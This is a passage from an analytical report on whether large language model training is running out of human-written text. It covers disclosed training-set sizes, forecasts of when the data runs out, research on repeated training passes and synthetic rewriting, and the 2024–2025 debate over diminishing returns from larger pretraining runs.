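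The team chose these overtraining factors using a simple model of a company maximizing profit from a fixed compute budget. The company spends compute on training and on answering customers, and customers buy more when the model is better or cheaper. Training almost compute-optimally is most profitable if customers respond only weakly to price, while overtraining becomes profitable if they respond more strongly. The most profitable factor is about 5 under one set of assumptions and around 100 under another. The team assumed these customer responses rather than measuring them, so the analysis shows that heavy overtraining can be profitable but not how much of it to expect. Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, had about 11 times the compute-optimal ratio of training data to parameters.

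### What developers have disclosed

Developers who release their models' parameters usually also say how many tokens they trained the models on. The shares in the table are relative to the central estimate of 300 trillion tokens.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training tokens | Share of effective stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 16 trillion | 5% |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 12% |
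| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 16 trillion | 5% |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 trillion | 8% |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion | 11% |

The DeepSeek figure comes from the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), which describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained the smaller Flash model on 32 trillion and the larger Pro model on 33 trillion.

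No model in the table comes close to using up the stock, and the largest training sets have stopped growing. If they had doubled every year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, the largest would have reached 60 trillion by April 2026. DeepSeek's 33 trillion is slightly below what Alibaba used a year earlier. The lack of growth could be an early sign of scarcity, but these companies also have less compute than the American leaders and may prefer better text to more of it. DeepSeek, for instance, filtered out automatically generated web pages and prioritized scientific papers and other long documents.

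The shares in the table also make text look more abundant than it is, because the effective stock counts the benefit of training on the same text several times. Without that factor of two to five, the stock is 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens. If Alibaba's 36 trillion tokens were all distinct human text, they would be between 24% and 60% of the distinct text worth training on. They were probably not all human text, since developers increasingly mix in text written by models. Nearly half of the 17 trillion tokens used to train Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee, were synthetic. Published totals rarely separate human text from synthetic text, or distinct text from repeats.

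DeepSeek's figures also show how quickly current designs use up text. V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on any one token. It trained on 673 tokens for every parameter in use, about 34 times the compute-optimal ratio of 20. By the formula *C* = 6*ND*, counting only the parameters in use, the run took about 10²⁵ FLOP. With that much compute, a compute-optimal model that uses all its parameters on every token would have needed less than 6 trillion tokens. At DeepSeek's ratio, a developer would reach 300 trillion tokens at about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 80 times V4-Pro's compute but only a thirty-fourth of the compute-optimal limit of 2.7 × 10²⁸.

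The largest users of text are probably the companies that disclose least. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how many tokens they train their leading models on, what share is synthetic, or how often they repeat the rest. The 2024 forecast already lacked official figures for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

Outside estimates of how much text a model was trained on can be misleading. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, which would be half the effective stock of human-written text. OpenAI has not disclosed the number. Dividing the model's estimated training compute by six times the 5.1 billion parameters it uses for each token gives a similar figure. If Epoch derived its estimate this way, it may have counted compute spent on reinforcement learning as training text.

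### Sites that turn crawlers away

The estimate of the stock starts from pages that Google has indexed, whether or not their owners allow AI training. Many owners have begun to refuse, either by listing unwanted crawlers in a file called robots.txt or by forbidding them in their terms of service. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains whose text appears in widely used training collections, including C4, a cleaned copy of part of the web. In the year to 2024, robots.txt restrictions closed off about 5% of the tokens in C4, and 28% of those from its most actively maintained and important sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

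If the same shares applied to the whole effective stock, the effect on the date would be modest. With demand doubling every year, losing 5% of the text would bring exhaustion forward by about four weeks, and losing 45% by ten months. But this calculation treats all tokens as equal, and the sites most likely to block crawlers are those with fresh, carefully edited text, such as newspapers. Blocks also work only if crawler operators respect them, and they do not remove copies that developers made earlier. Blocking therefore probably does more to favour established developers and older text than to change the total.

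### What would count as running out

OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes two well-known claims that human-written text has already run out. Elon Musk claimed that "all human data for AI training has been exhausted", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the world has reached "peak data". When Musk made his claim in January 2025, the largest training set any developer had disclosed held 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of Epoch's effective stock. He would have been closer to the truth if he meant the curated books, papers and code that Epoch counted in 2022.

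Villalobos and colleagues define running out more strictly, as the point at which a single model's training set is as large as the effective stock. Outsiders would struggle to observe this, because the developers most likely to get there first keep their totals secret and the stock could be a third of the central estimate or three times as large. A more practical sign would be a developer reporting that its new flagship model used ten times the compute of the previous one but hardly any more distinct human text, and giving lack of supply as the reason. Another would be a shift in spending from compute to data. The team notes that leading laboratories spend far more on compute than on data, and expects this to reverse if data becomes the bottleneck.

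None of these events would stop progress at once. A developer could keep the 300 trillion tokens and enlarge the model. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring as much improvement as compute-optimal scaling by a factor of up to 100. Getting most of that improvement would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute, and they expect this approach to sustain three to six more years of slowing improvement before a plateau. They also expect developers to find a way round the shortage before then, partly because scarcity will attract investment in finding one.

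The 2022 forecast was just as cautious about the consequences. Villalobos and colleagues called their assumptions "unrealistic" because they had allowed for no major improvement in how efficiently models use data. Although they predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2026, they gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. That figure is a rough judgement, the geometric mean of answers from some of Epoch's staff.

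### Grading the two forecasts

| Test | 2022: high-quality text used up around 2024 | 2024: effective stock used up between 2026 and 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Named mechanism | Met | Met |
| Paradigm scope | Met | Met |
| Timing precision | Met | Partly met |
| Deployment economics | Not met | Partly met |
| Outcome by October 2026 | Failed: training sets passed the estimated stock and kept growing | Open |

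Both forecasts give a cause that others can measure, and they apply only to training on human text. The 2022 paper lists synthetic data, better data efficiency and learning from other kinds of data as ways its projection could fail. The 2024 paper says developers will probably overcome the bottleneck.

The older forecast gets a higher grade on timing than the 2024 one. It gave a date and a quantity, and in 2022 most leading developers still published the size of their training sets, so anyone could see the crossing when it came. The 2024 forecast gave a range and an event, but its authors already knew that some of the most important developers had stopped reporting those sizes.

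Neither forecast fully meets the test on economics. The 2022 forecast considered how much compute developers could afford for training, but not what it would cost to run the models or what customers would pay. It therefore left out overtraining, which has since become one of the main reasons developers want so much text. The 2024 paper weighs revenue against the cost of running a model, but it uses assumed figures for demand and does not address whether anyone would earn enough to pay for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

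## Training when fresh text is scarce

Running out of fresh text slows progress only if developers have nothing to replace it with. The two main substitutes, training on the same text several times and having a language model rewrite it, both require extra compute. Reinforcement learning is another option, with its own limits. Using compute to make up for scarce text makes sense because compute is growing much faster. Kim and colleagues estimate that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, while web text grows about 3%. Researchers disagree about how much fresh text a given amount of extra compute can replace, and how quickly that amount falls.

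### Training on the same text again

Most large language models before 2023 were trained for only one epoch, meaning one pass through the training text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters to find out how much further passes help. Their largest comparison used two models with 8.7 billion parameters, each trained on 178 billion tokens. One made a single pass through its text, and the other made four passes through 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

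They summarized their results in a decay law. *U* is the number of distinct tokens, *R* is the number of extra passes after the first, and *R\** is a constant that they estimated from the experiments:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1-e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

*D'* is the effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have given the same loss. The team estimated *R\** at about 15. Three extra passes then give 3.7*U*, nearly as good as the 4*U* that fresh text would provide. With many passes, the exponential term approaches zero and *D'* approaches 16*U*, so repetition can never help more than having 16 times as much fresh text. The team also found that mixing Python code into English text could double the effective data, even when they tested the models only on ordinary language.

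Kim and colleagues found that extra passes can make a model worse, whereas this formula predicts that at worst they have no effect. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, and after enough passes its loss on unseen text began to rise because it was overfitting, or learning details of its training text that do not recur elsewhere. Making the model larger did not solve the problem. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the team chose the best number of passes for each.

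Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen loss rise in some runs. They acknowledged that their formula does not cover such cases and left most of those runs out when fitting it. Their decay law also describes a moderate shortage of text for the size of the model, while Kim's team tested a severe one. Muennighoff's 8.7-billion-parameter model had five distinct tokens per parameter, and Kim's had two thirds of a token.

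### Regularization and ensembles

Kim's team used weight decay, a form of regularization, to discourage overfitting. It shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if training on the text keeps increasing it. The best setting for their largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. With stronger weight decay, loss fell steadily as the models grew from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

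The team then tried ensembling, which means training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. Each model starts from different random parameters and sees the text in a different order, so it learns somewhat different patterns.

| Recipe at 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss | Distinct text the standard recipe would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | |
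| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The lower two losses are extrapolations to infinitely large models, and the one in the last row is also extrapolated to an ensemble of infinitely many models. Among the models that Kim and colleagues actually trained, the best single one gave the same improvement as having 2.09 times as much text, and the best ensemble, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, gave the same improvement as having 3.75 times as much. They repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar ratios.

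These gains take a lot of compute. Under Kim's rule for ensembles, each of the five models makes about 16 passes over the data. By the formula *C* = 6*ND*, training all five takes 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as a compute-optimal run on 200 million tokens. To reduce the compute needed for use after training, the team had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models write new text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on that text mixed with the original. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of its size, though the method still requires training all eight models first.

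In a more practical test, Kim's team continued training a finished 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of four such models averaged 40.4% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The comparison overstates the ensemble's advantage, because part of its gain came from smaller training batches, which the single model did not use.

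Other forms of regularization may add a little more. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, had models learn from each passage twice, once as written and once with random tokens hidden. This lowered loss in models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, even when weight decay was already strong. They estimate the benefit is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text, based on experiments with 200 to 400 million tokens.

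A developer can make each of these gains only once, but demand for text keeps growing. If training sets double every year, a fivefold gain in data efficiency covers about 2.3 years of growth, and a 1.3-fold gain covers less than five months.

### When another pass stops helping

Several teams published scaling laws for scarce data in 2026. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept the Hoffmann formula, counted repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and added a penalty for overfitting:

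$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{b}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

Each extra pass reduces the third term and increases the fourth, so loss can rise as well as fall. The penalty grows with the size of the model and shrinks with the amount of distinct text. The team fitted this law to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty coefficient *P* by about 70%, which fits Kim's finding.

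They tested a fuller version of the law by using it to plan new runs. For 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the Hoffmann formula gives a 700-million-parameter model and ten passes over the text, and that run reached a perplexity of 20.4. Their own law gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that run reached a better perplexity of 17.7. A developer who has more compute but no more text should therefore spend much of it on a larger model.

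In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) also found that larger models tolerate less repetition. They mixed 100 million tokens of specialist text with a larger general collection. A 50-million-parameter model did better with 16 passes over the specialist text than with eight. At 520 million parameters, eight passes beat 16 in all twelve paired runs and used half as many tokens.

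But this trend depends on whether the text grows along with the model. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each repeated run directly with runs on fresh text, using models with 23 to 361 million parameters. Tokens in the second pass were worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. With further passes, the average repeated token falls to half the value of a fresh one at about

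$$R_c \approx 2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

passes, where *D* counts all training tokens, including repeats. That is between five and six passes at 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300. The size of the model hardly matters once this ratio is fixed. If the supply of text stays at 1 billion tokens, however, the best number of passes falls from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to four for one with 2 billion.

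A fixed supply of text also limits how much compute is useful. With 500 million distinct tokens, Chai and Xiong's fit gives the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes through the text, and any more compute raises loss. But they used the same training recipe throughout, and Kim's results suggest that stronger weight decay would change this limit. The order of the text matters too. Replaying one block several times before moving on to the next raised loss by as much as 0.46 bits per byte (another form of log-perplexity), which is a very large difference.

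Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, returned to Muennighoff's decay law but let *R\** vary. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens and found

$$R^{*}=K\left(\frac{U}{N}\right)^{-0.42}N^{-0.41},\qquad \ln K=10.93$$

Their law divides training into three regimes, according to what would lower the loss:

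- In the compute-bound regime, more passes over the same text still help.
- In the data-bound regime, repetition has given all it can, and only fresh text helps.
- In the model-bound regime, neither more passes nor more text helps, and the developer needs a larger model.

Because *R\** falls as models grow, larger models reach the data-bound regime after fewer passes. Qin's team found that *R\** also falls as tokens per parameter increase, whereas Chai and Xiong found that repeats kept more of their value in runs with more tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to the Qin team's method, which infers the value of a repeat from a fitted curve. Where that curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in loss becomes a large error in the inferred amount of data. Qin's team acknowledges that errors in the underlying fit carry over into its estimates.

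### The compute cost of a missing doubling

Suppose a developer has *U* tokens of fresh text, or 20 per parameter, and wants the loss that the same model would have reached on 2*U*. Under Muennighoff's law, the effective data must equal 2*U*:

$$U+15U\left(1-e^{-R/15}\right)=2U \quad\Rightarrow\quad R=15\ln\frac{15}{14}=1.035$$

The developer trains on 2.035*U* tokens in total, which takes 1.7% more compute than the equivalent training on 2*U* fresh tokens. With Qin's varying *R\**, the extra compute is 4.0% for a 600-million-parameter model and 1.5% for one with 7 billion. The table shows the extra compute in each case.

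| Missing doublings of text | Muennighoff and colleagues, any size | Qin and colleagues, 600 million parameters | Qin and colleagues, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8% | 34% |
| 2 | 9% | 64% | Impossible |
| 3 | 30% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 4 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Under both laws, repetition can replace the first missing doubling of fresh text at these model sizes. Both also set a firm limit on how many more doublings it can replace, though the limits differ. Above about 18 billion parameters, Qin's constants imply that repetition could not replace even one doubling.

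That last figure lies far outside the range of Qin's experiments, and some evidence suggests it is too pessimistic. For Muennighoff's 8.7-billion-parameter model, Qin's constants imply that four passes over 44 billion tokens should raise loss by about 2% compared with fresh text, but the measured increase was 0.5%. This is a rough check because the two teams used different text and tokenizers, but it is one of the few available for models above 3 billion parameters.

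### Rewriting the text

Synthetic data could raise the ceiling by giving the model new wording to learn from. The commonest method is rewriting, which Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, carried out as follows:

1. Take a human-written document, usually a web page.
2. Give it to a language model, the rewriter, with an instruction to turn it into a mathematical explanation, a list of questions and answers, a table or a tutorial.
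3. Save the result as a new training document.
4. Mix the new documents with human-written ones in a chosen proportion, and train the target model on the mixture.

A rewriter with *Nᵣ* parameters uses about 2*Nᵣ* operations to read each original token and another 2*Nᵣ* to write each new one. Training a target model with *N* parameters on that new token takes 6*N* operations. A rewriter as large as the target therefore adds two thirds to the compute used for each rewritten token. A 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter adds only about 5% when the target has 22 billion parameters.

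Researchers at Meta trained over 1,000 models, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With larger amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of rephrased text was close to 30%. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbook-style synthetic text alone gave worse results in many subjects. Using a model with more than about 8 billion parameters to rephrase the text did not reliably produce better training text.

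Synthetic text can also bring diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes a system that turns web documents into mathematical training material. Roberts and colleagues, who reviewed this work, report that a 123-billion-parameter model wrote the material, and that gains for the models trained on it, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters, levelled off near 300 billion tokens. Larger models needed fewer tokens to reach that plateau.

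Roberts's team first studied the case where human text is plentiful. The best share of rewritten text rose with the compute budget, from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP, partly because the rewriter's compute shrinks relative to the target's. They predicted the 32% figure from much smaller runs, then trained a 22-billion-parameter model at that share. It averaged 0.983 bits per byte across 16 text sources (lower is better), compared with 1.061 for a model trained on human text alone. It also beat the rewriter on ten of the 16, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute.

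About a third of that average improvement came from one source, a collection of computer code. The rewriter had trained on far more code than the human-written collection contained, so its rewrites could add knowledge missing from it. On ordinary web text from the C4 collection, the mixture did no better than human text alone. This run shows that rewriting can help a fairly large model, but part of the gain came from text that only the rewriter had trained on.

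The team's second set of experiments is a better test of scarcity. They used only 5 billion human-written tokens and trained each rewriter on those same tokens, making it the same size as the model it rewrote text for. The only outside data was 7 million tokens of sample rewrites, which taught the rewriter to follow instructions. Models trained on human text alone began to overfit after three passes. Adding rewrites let models of every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters reach a lower loss than human text alone could give. The best share of rewritten text for the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 13% to 71% as the compute budget grew from the equivalent of three passes to 24. Rewrites improved results in mathematics and code at every budget, but human text alone did slightly better on question answering up to six passes' worth of compute.

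Qin and colleagues are more pessimistic about rewriting too. They found that it beat repetition only for small models trained on little text, and they extrapolate that it becomes ineffective at 7 billion parameters. The 22-billion-parameter run counts against that limit as a general rule, but it does not refute the forecast for scarce text, because that run had as much human text as it needed.

### Model collapse

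In a 2024 article in Nature, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues argued that training on generated text can damage models, an effect they called model collapse. They trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. According to the summary in *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), the models lose the rare words, facts and styles in the tails of the original distribution, and what they have learned drifts towards a poor approximation of the original text.

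Model collapse happens because a finite sample leaves out rare things. Suppose a phrase accounts for one in a million of the phrases a model produces, and the next model trains on a million phrases of that output. The phrase has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If it doesn't appear, neither the next model nor any later one in the series can learn it. Common phrases last much longer. For simple statistical models, *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that the time before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text, so collapse can take many generations.

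The main reply is that the argument depends on throwing the original text away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues for adding each generation's output to the human text instead of replacing it, so that the rare phrase stays in every training set. Several studies have found that errors remain bounded when this is done, according to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025). Kim and colleagues criticize the experiments behind the reply for not matching the amounts of compute or data, but their own results support it. When they trained a 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of real text and text written by another model of the same size, the new model had a clearly lower loss than the one that wrote the text.

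Developers' use of rewriting is closer to the setup in the reply than to the original experiment, because each rewrite starts from a human-written document and the human text stays in the training mixture. Collapse is a greater danger when developers gather new web pages without knowing which ones a model wrote. Roberts's team guarded against this by using only pages archived before 2023. That works for old text but cannot identify new human writing.

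### The distance from frontier scale

The largest of these runs, Roberts's 22-billion-parameter model, used 10²² FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The experiments that restrict the supply of text are even smaller. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, 750 times as many as in Muennighoff's four-pass run, 6,600 times as many as in Roberts's scarcity experiments and 165,000 times as many as in Kim's main experiments.

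This distance matters because the laws' predictions diverge as they approach frontier scale. In a run like DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, with 673 tokens for each of the 49 billion parameters in use, Chai and Xiong's formula would allow about 13 passes over a smaller collection before the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one. By Qin's formula, repeated tokens in the same run would be worth about 4% of fresh ones. Repetition could therefore supply several more doublings if Chai and Xiong's formula is right, but would be almost worthless in a run of this kind if Qin's is. Both figures are long extrapolations from models with fewer than a billion parameters and without DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design.

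The more compute-intensive remedies would be impractical at full scale. A compute-optimal run on the whole effective stock of human text would already take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and nobody could supply the 10,000 times more compute needed for an ensemble like Kim's. Developers at that scale could still use stronger weight decay, a few extra passes over the text and a relatively small rewriter. Kim's figures suggest that stronger weight decay is worth about as much as doubling the text, if the gain holds at that scale.

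### Grading the claim of a slowdown

Villalobos and colleagues made the most careful version of the claim in 2024. They forecast that once fresh text runs out, making models larger would by itself sustain only three to six more years of slowing improvement.

| Test | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Named mechanism | Partly met | Researchers can measure how missing text affects loss, but the step from loss to the abilities of the best systems remains a gap. |
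| Paradigm scope | Met | The claim covers pretraining on human text and makes an explicit exception for synthetic data and better data efficiency. |
| Timing precision | Partly met | It gives a range of years but no level of performance that would count as a slowdown or plateau. |
| Deployment economics | Partly met | It estimates the compute that larger models would need, without comparing the cost with what customers would pay for the improvement. |

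The claim remains open because no developer has disclosed a model that used up the effective stock. The experiments make an abrupt stop unlikely, since a second pass over the same text carries almost no penalty and rewriting text helped in every test Roberts's team ran on mathematics and code under scarcity. They are consistent with a gradual slowdown, in which each further doubling of the missing text takes more compute to replace, until replacement becomes impossible.

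A broader claim is that AI progress as a whole will slow because text is running out. To pass the scope test, this claim needs a separate argument that rewriting existing text, better regularization and reinforcement learning cannot make up for the shortage. Qin's law could supply the part of that argument about repetition and rewriting, if it held for models a hundred times larger than those it was based on.

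## The claim that bigger pretraining runs have stopped paying

In November 2024 several news organizations reported that the next models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had improved less than the companies expected. Employees blamed a shortage of good text, among other things. Commentators soon generalized from the reports to claim that bigger pretraining runs are no longer worthwhile, and people still make that claim two years later.

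### The reports on Orion, Gemini and Claude

The Information, a technology news site, published the first report, which was about Orion, OpenAI's internal name for the intended successor to GPT-4. The Obsolete Newsletter, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, quotes the main passages. In May 2024 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that Orion would probably be significantly better than the previous flagship. Employees who later tested it agreed it was better, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Orion did well on language tasks but might be no better at coding, and it might cost more to run. Employees and other researchers said that good text was running short, and that the synthetic text used to supplement it made new models resemble old ones.

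Orion had matched GPT-4 after only 20% of its training, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024), or after a quarter, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Dataconomy concluded that the remaining 80% was unlikely to bring significant advances. The Hoffmann formula suggests otherwise. OpenAI has not published Orion's size, but for a model with 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, the loss added by finite text falls over the last four fifths of the run by

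$$\frac{2085.43}{(2.8\times10^{12})^{0.3658}}-\frac{2085.43}{(1.4\times10^{13})^{0.3658}}\approx 0.058-0.032=0.026$$

That is as large as the gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla, and Chinchilla was clearly the better model. Gains slow later in a run, but they are still large enough to matter.

Bloomberg followed within days, in an article that NDTV republished as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*. Its sources said Orion fell short on coding questions it had not trained on, partly because OpenAI had too little code to train it on. Google's next Gemini model was also below internal expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than the older version, but by less than its size and cost justified.

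The Reuters report *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) cited three sources who described delays and disappointing results at major laboratories. It also listed problems that are not evidence about the returns to scale, such as power shortages and hardware failures during long runs.

Two of the companies' heads disagreed with the reports. Altman wrote, "There is no wall." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he saw no evidence that progress was levelling off, though he added it could stop at any time. He called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing.

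The claim grew broader as more outlets reported it. Axios' *AI's "bigger is better" faith begins to dim* (2024) treated Orion as a reason to doubt the strategy of building larger models. Two weeks later, Sparks (2024) wrote in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* that the era of "explosive, exponential AI growth" might be ending. Lovely was more careful, concluding that returns to larger pretraining runs were levelling off. He distinguished this from deep learning hitting a wall, and thought longer reasoning might keep progress going.

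### Sutskever and Ord

Ilya Sutskever gave the claim its best-known wording. He was an early and influential advocate of scaling at OpenAI, and left in 2024 to found a rival, Safe Superintelligence. He told Hu and Tong that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The following month he told NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, that "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", as Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports. He repeated the claim about text, arguing that compute keeps growing while text does not, because there is only one internet. He expected agents and synthetic data to come next.

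A year later Sutskever made a different claim in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he said the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years, and that an age of research would follow. In 2024 he had placed it in the 2010s. He forecast that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform what AI can do. The Decoder reports that part of his reasoning was that text for pretraining is finite and that models need to learn more efficiently, as people do.

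Lovely noted that Safe Superintelligence had much less money than its competitors, so Sutskever stood to gain if people stopped believing in scale. Altman and Amodei had the opposite interest, since they were raising money for larger runs.

Ord wrote in October 2025 that the growth of pretraining compute had stalled "in the last year or two". He was describing how much compute developers used, whereas the press reports were about the results they got from it.

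People who say that bigger pretraining runs have stopped paying may mean any of three things. Ord claims that the runs stopped growing. The press reports said that the runs grew but improved the models less than expected. Sutskever later claimed that no amount of pretraining will lead to general intelligence, even if each run brings exactly the gain that the scaling law predicts. Marcus had argued much the same in 2022. A developer's compute records could settle the first claim and its loss measurements could help with the second, but neither would settle the third.

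### How much improvement to expect

Judging whether a run disappointed requires knowing what the curve predicted. In Kaplan's scaling law, loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute gives

$$\frac{L(10C)}{L(C)}=10^{-0.05}\approx 0.89$$

Ten times the compute therefore cuts reducible loss, the part that a better model could remove, by about 11%. Kaplan's formula has no floor, so it treats the whole loss as reducible. The Hoffmann formula subtracts a floor first. With the corrected constants and the best balance of size and text, the remaining loss falls as compute to the power −0.178:

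$$\frac{ab}{a+b}=\frac{0.3478\times0.3658}{0.3478+0.3658}\approx 0.178$$

Ten times the compute then removes 34% of the reducible loss. Starting from Chinchilla, that cuts the total loss by only 2.7%.

| Increase in compute | Cut in reducible loss, Kaplan (no floor) | Cut in reducible loss, Hoffmann (with floor) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11% | 34% |
| 67 times | 19% | 53% |
| 100 times | 21% | 56% |
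| 1,000 times | 29% | 71% |

The second row is roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, which takes about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. Orion was a smaller step. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote when it came out that each half-point in the version number stood for about ten times the pretraining compute. By either formula, a tenfold increase should bring only about 60% of the proportional cut that came with GPT-4, so the curve did not predict that Orion would repeat the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

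Readers of the original graphs could easily miss how slowly loss falls as compute grows. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay by Ord, points out that both axes are logarithmic and that the plots are clipped and rescaled, so loss appears to head steadily towards very low levels. Even if the curve holds perfectly, a larger training run can be a poor investment. Amodei told an interviewer that the cost of training a leading model would rise from $100 million in 2024 to $100 billion in the coming years. If the price of compute stayed the same, that thousandfold increase would cut loss by 29%, using Kaplan's exponent. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, asked in October 2024 whether anyone would really train models that cost hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, and said that "at some point, the scaling paradigm breaks down".

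Brown also had a cheaper alternative in mind. He said that letting a poker program search for 20 seconds had improved its play as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker programs search through possible hands, so the figure does not carry over to language models. But it helps explain why a larger pretraining run could look like a poor use of money in late 2024 even if the model performed exactly as predicted.

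### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and called it the company's largest model so far. In OpenAI's own tests it solved 36.7% of the problems in AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, the company's standard chat model. But o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, solved 87.3%.

GPT-4.5 was also very expensive, at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the model from its developer service in July 2025, saying the newer GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many tasks for much less money.

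GPT-4.5 therefore partly supports and partly weakens the press reports. The larger run did produce a better model, but customers could buy more of what they wanted elsewhere for less. The model would have been a commercial disappointment even if its loss had fallen exactly as the scaling law predicted.

Many people took GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as further evidence of a wall because it seemed a smaller advance than its name suggested. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and expected this to reverse with GPT-6. OpenAI had put more effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model, which it could sell for $1.25 per million input tokens. Results from a smaller run cannot show that bigger runs no longer bring worthwhile gains. The smaller run is consistent with Ord's claim that the runs had stopped growing, at least at OpenAI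 in 2025.

### Small models that beat large ones

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who formerly led the AI company Cohere's research lab, asked whether bigger is always better. She went further in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, arguing that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. For example, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Cohere's Aya 23 with 8 billion outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. She also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, not performance on actual tasks, a point Dubach (2026) highlights in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*.

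The comparison with BLOOM is weaker than it looks because BLOOM was trained on only about 366 billion tokens, or two per parameter, a tenth of the compute-optimal ratio. The scaling law itself implies that a large model trained on so little data is easy to beat.

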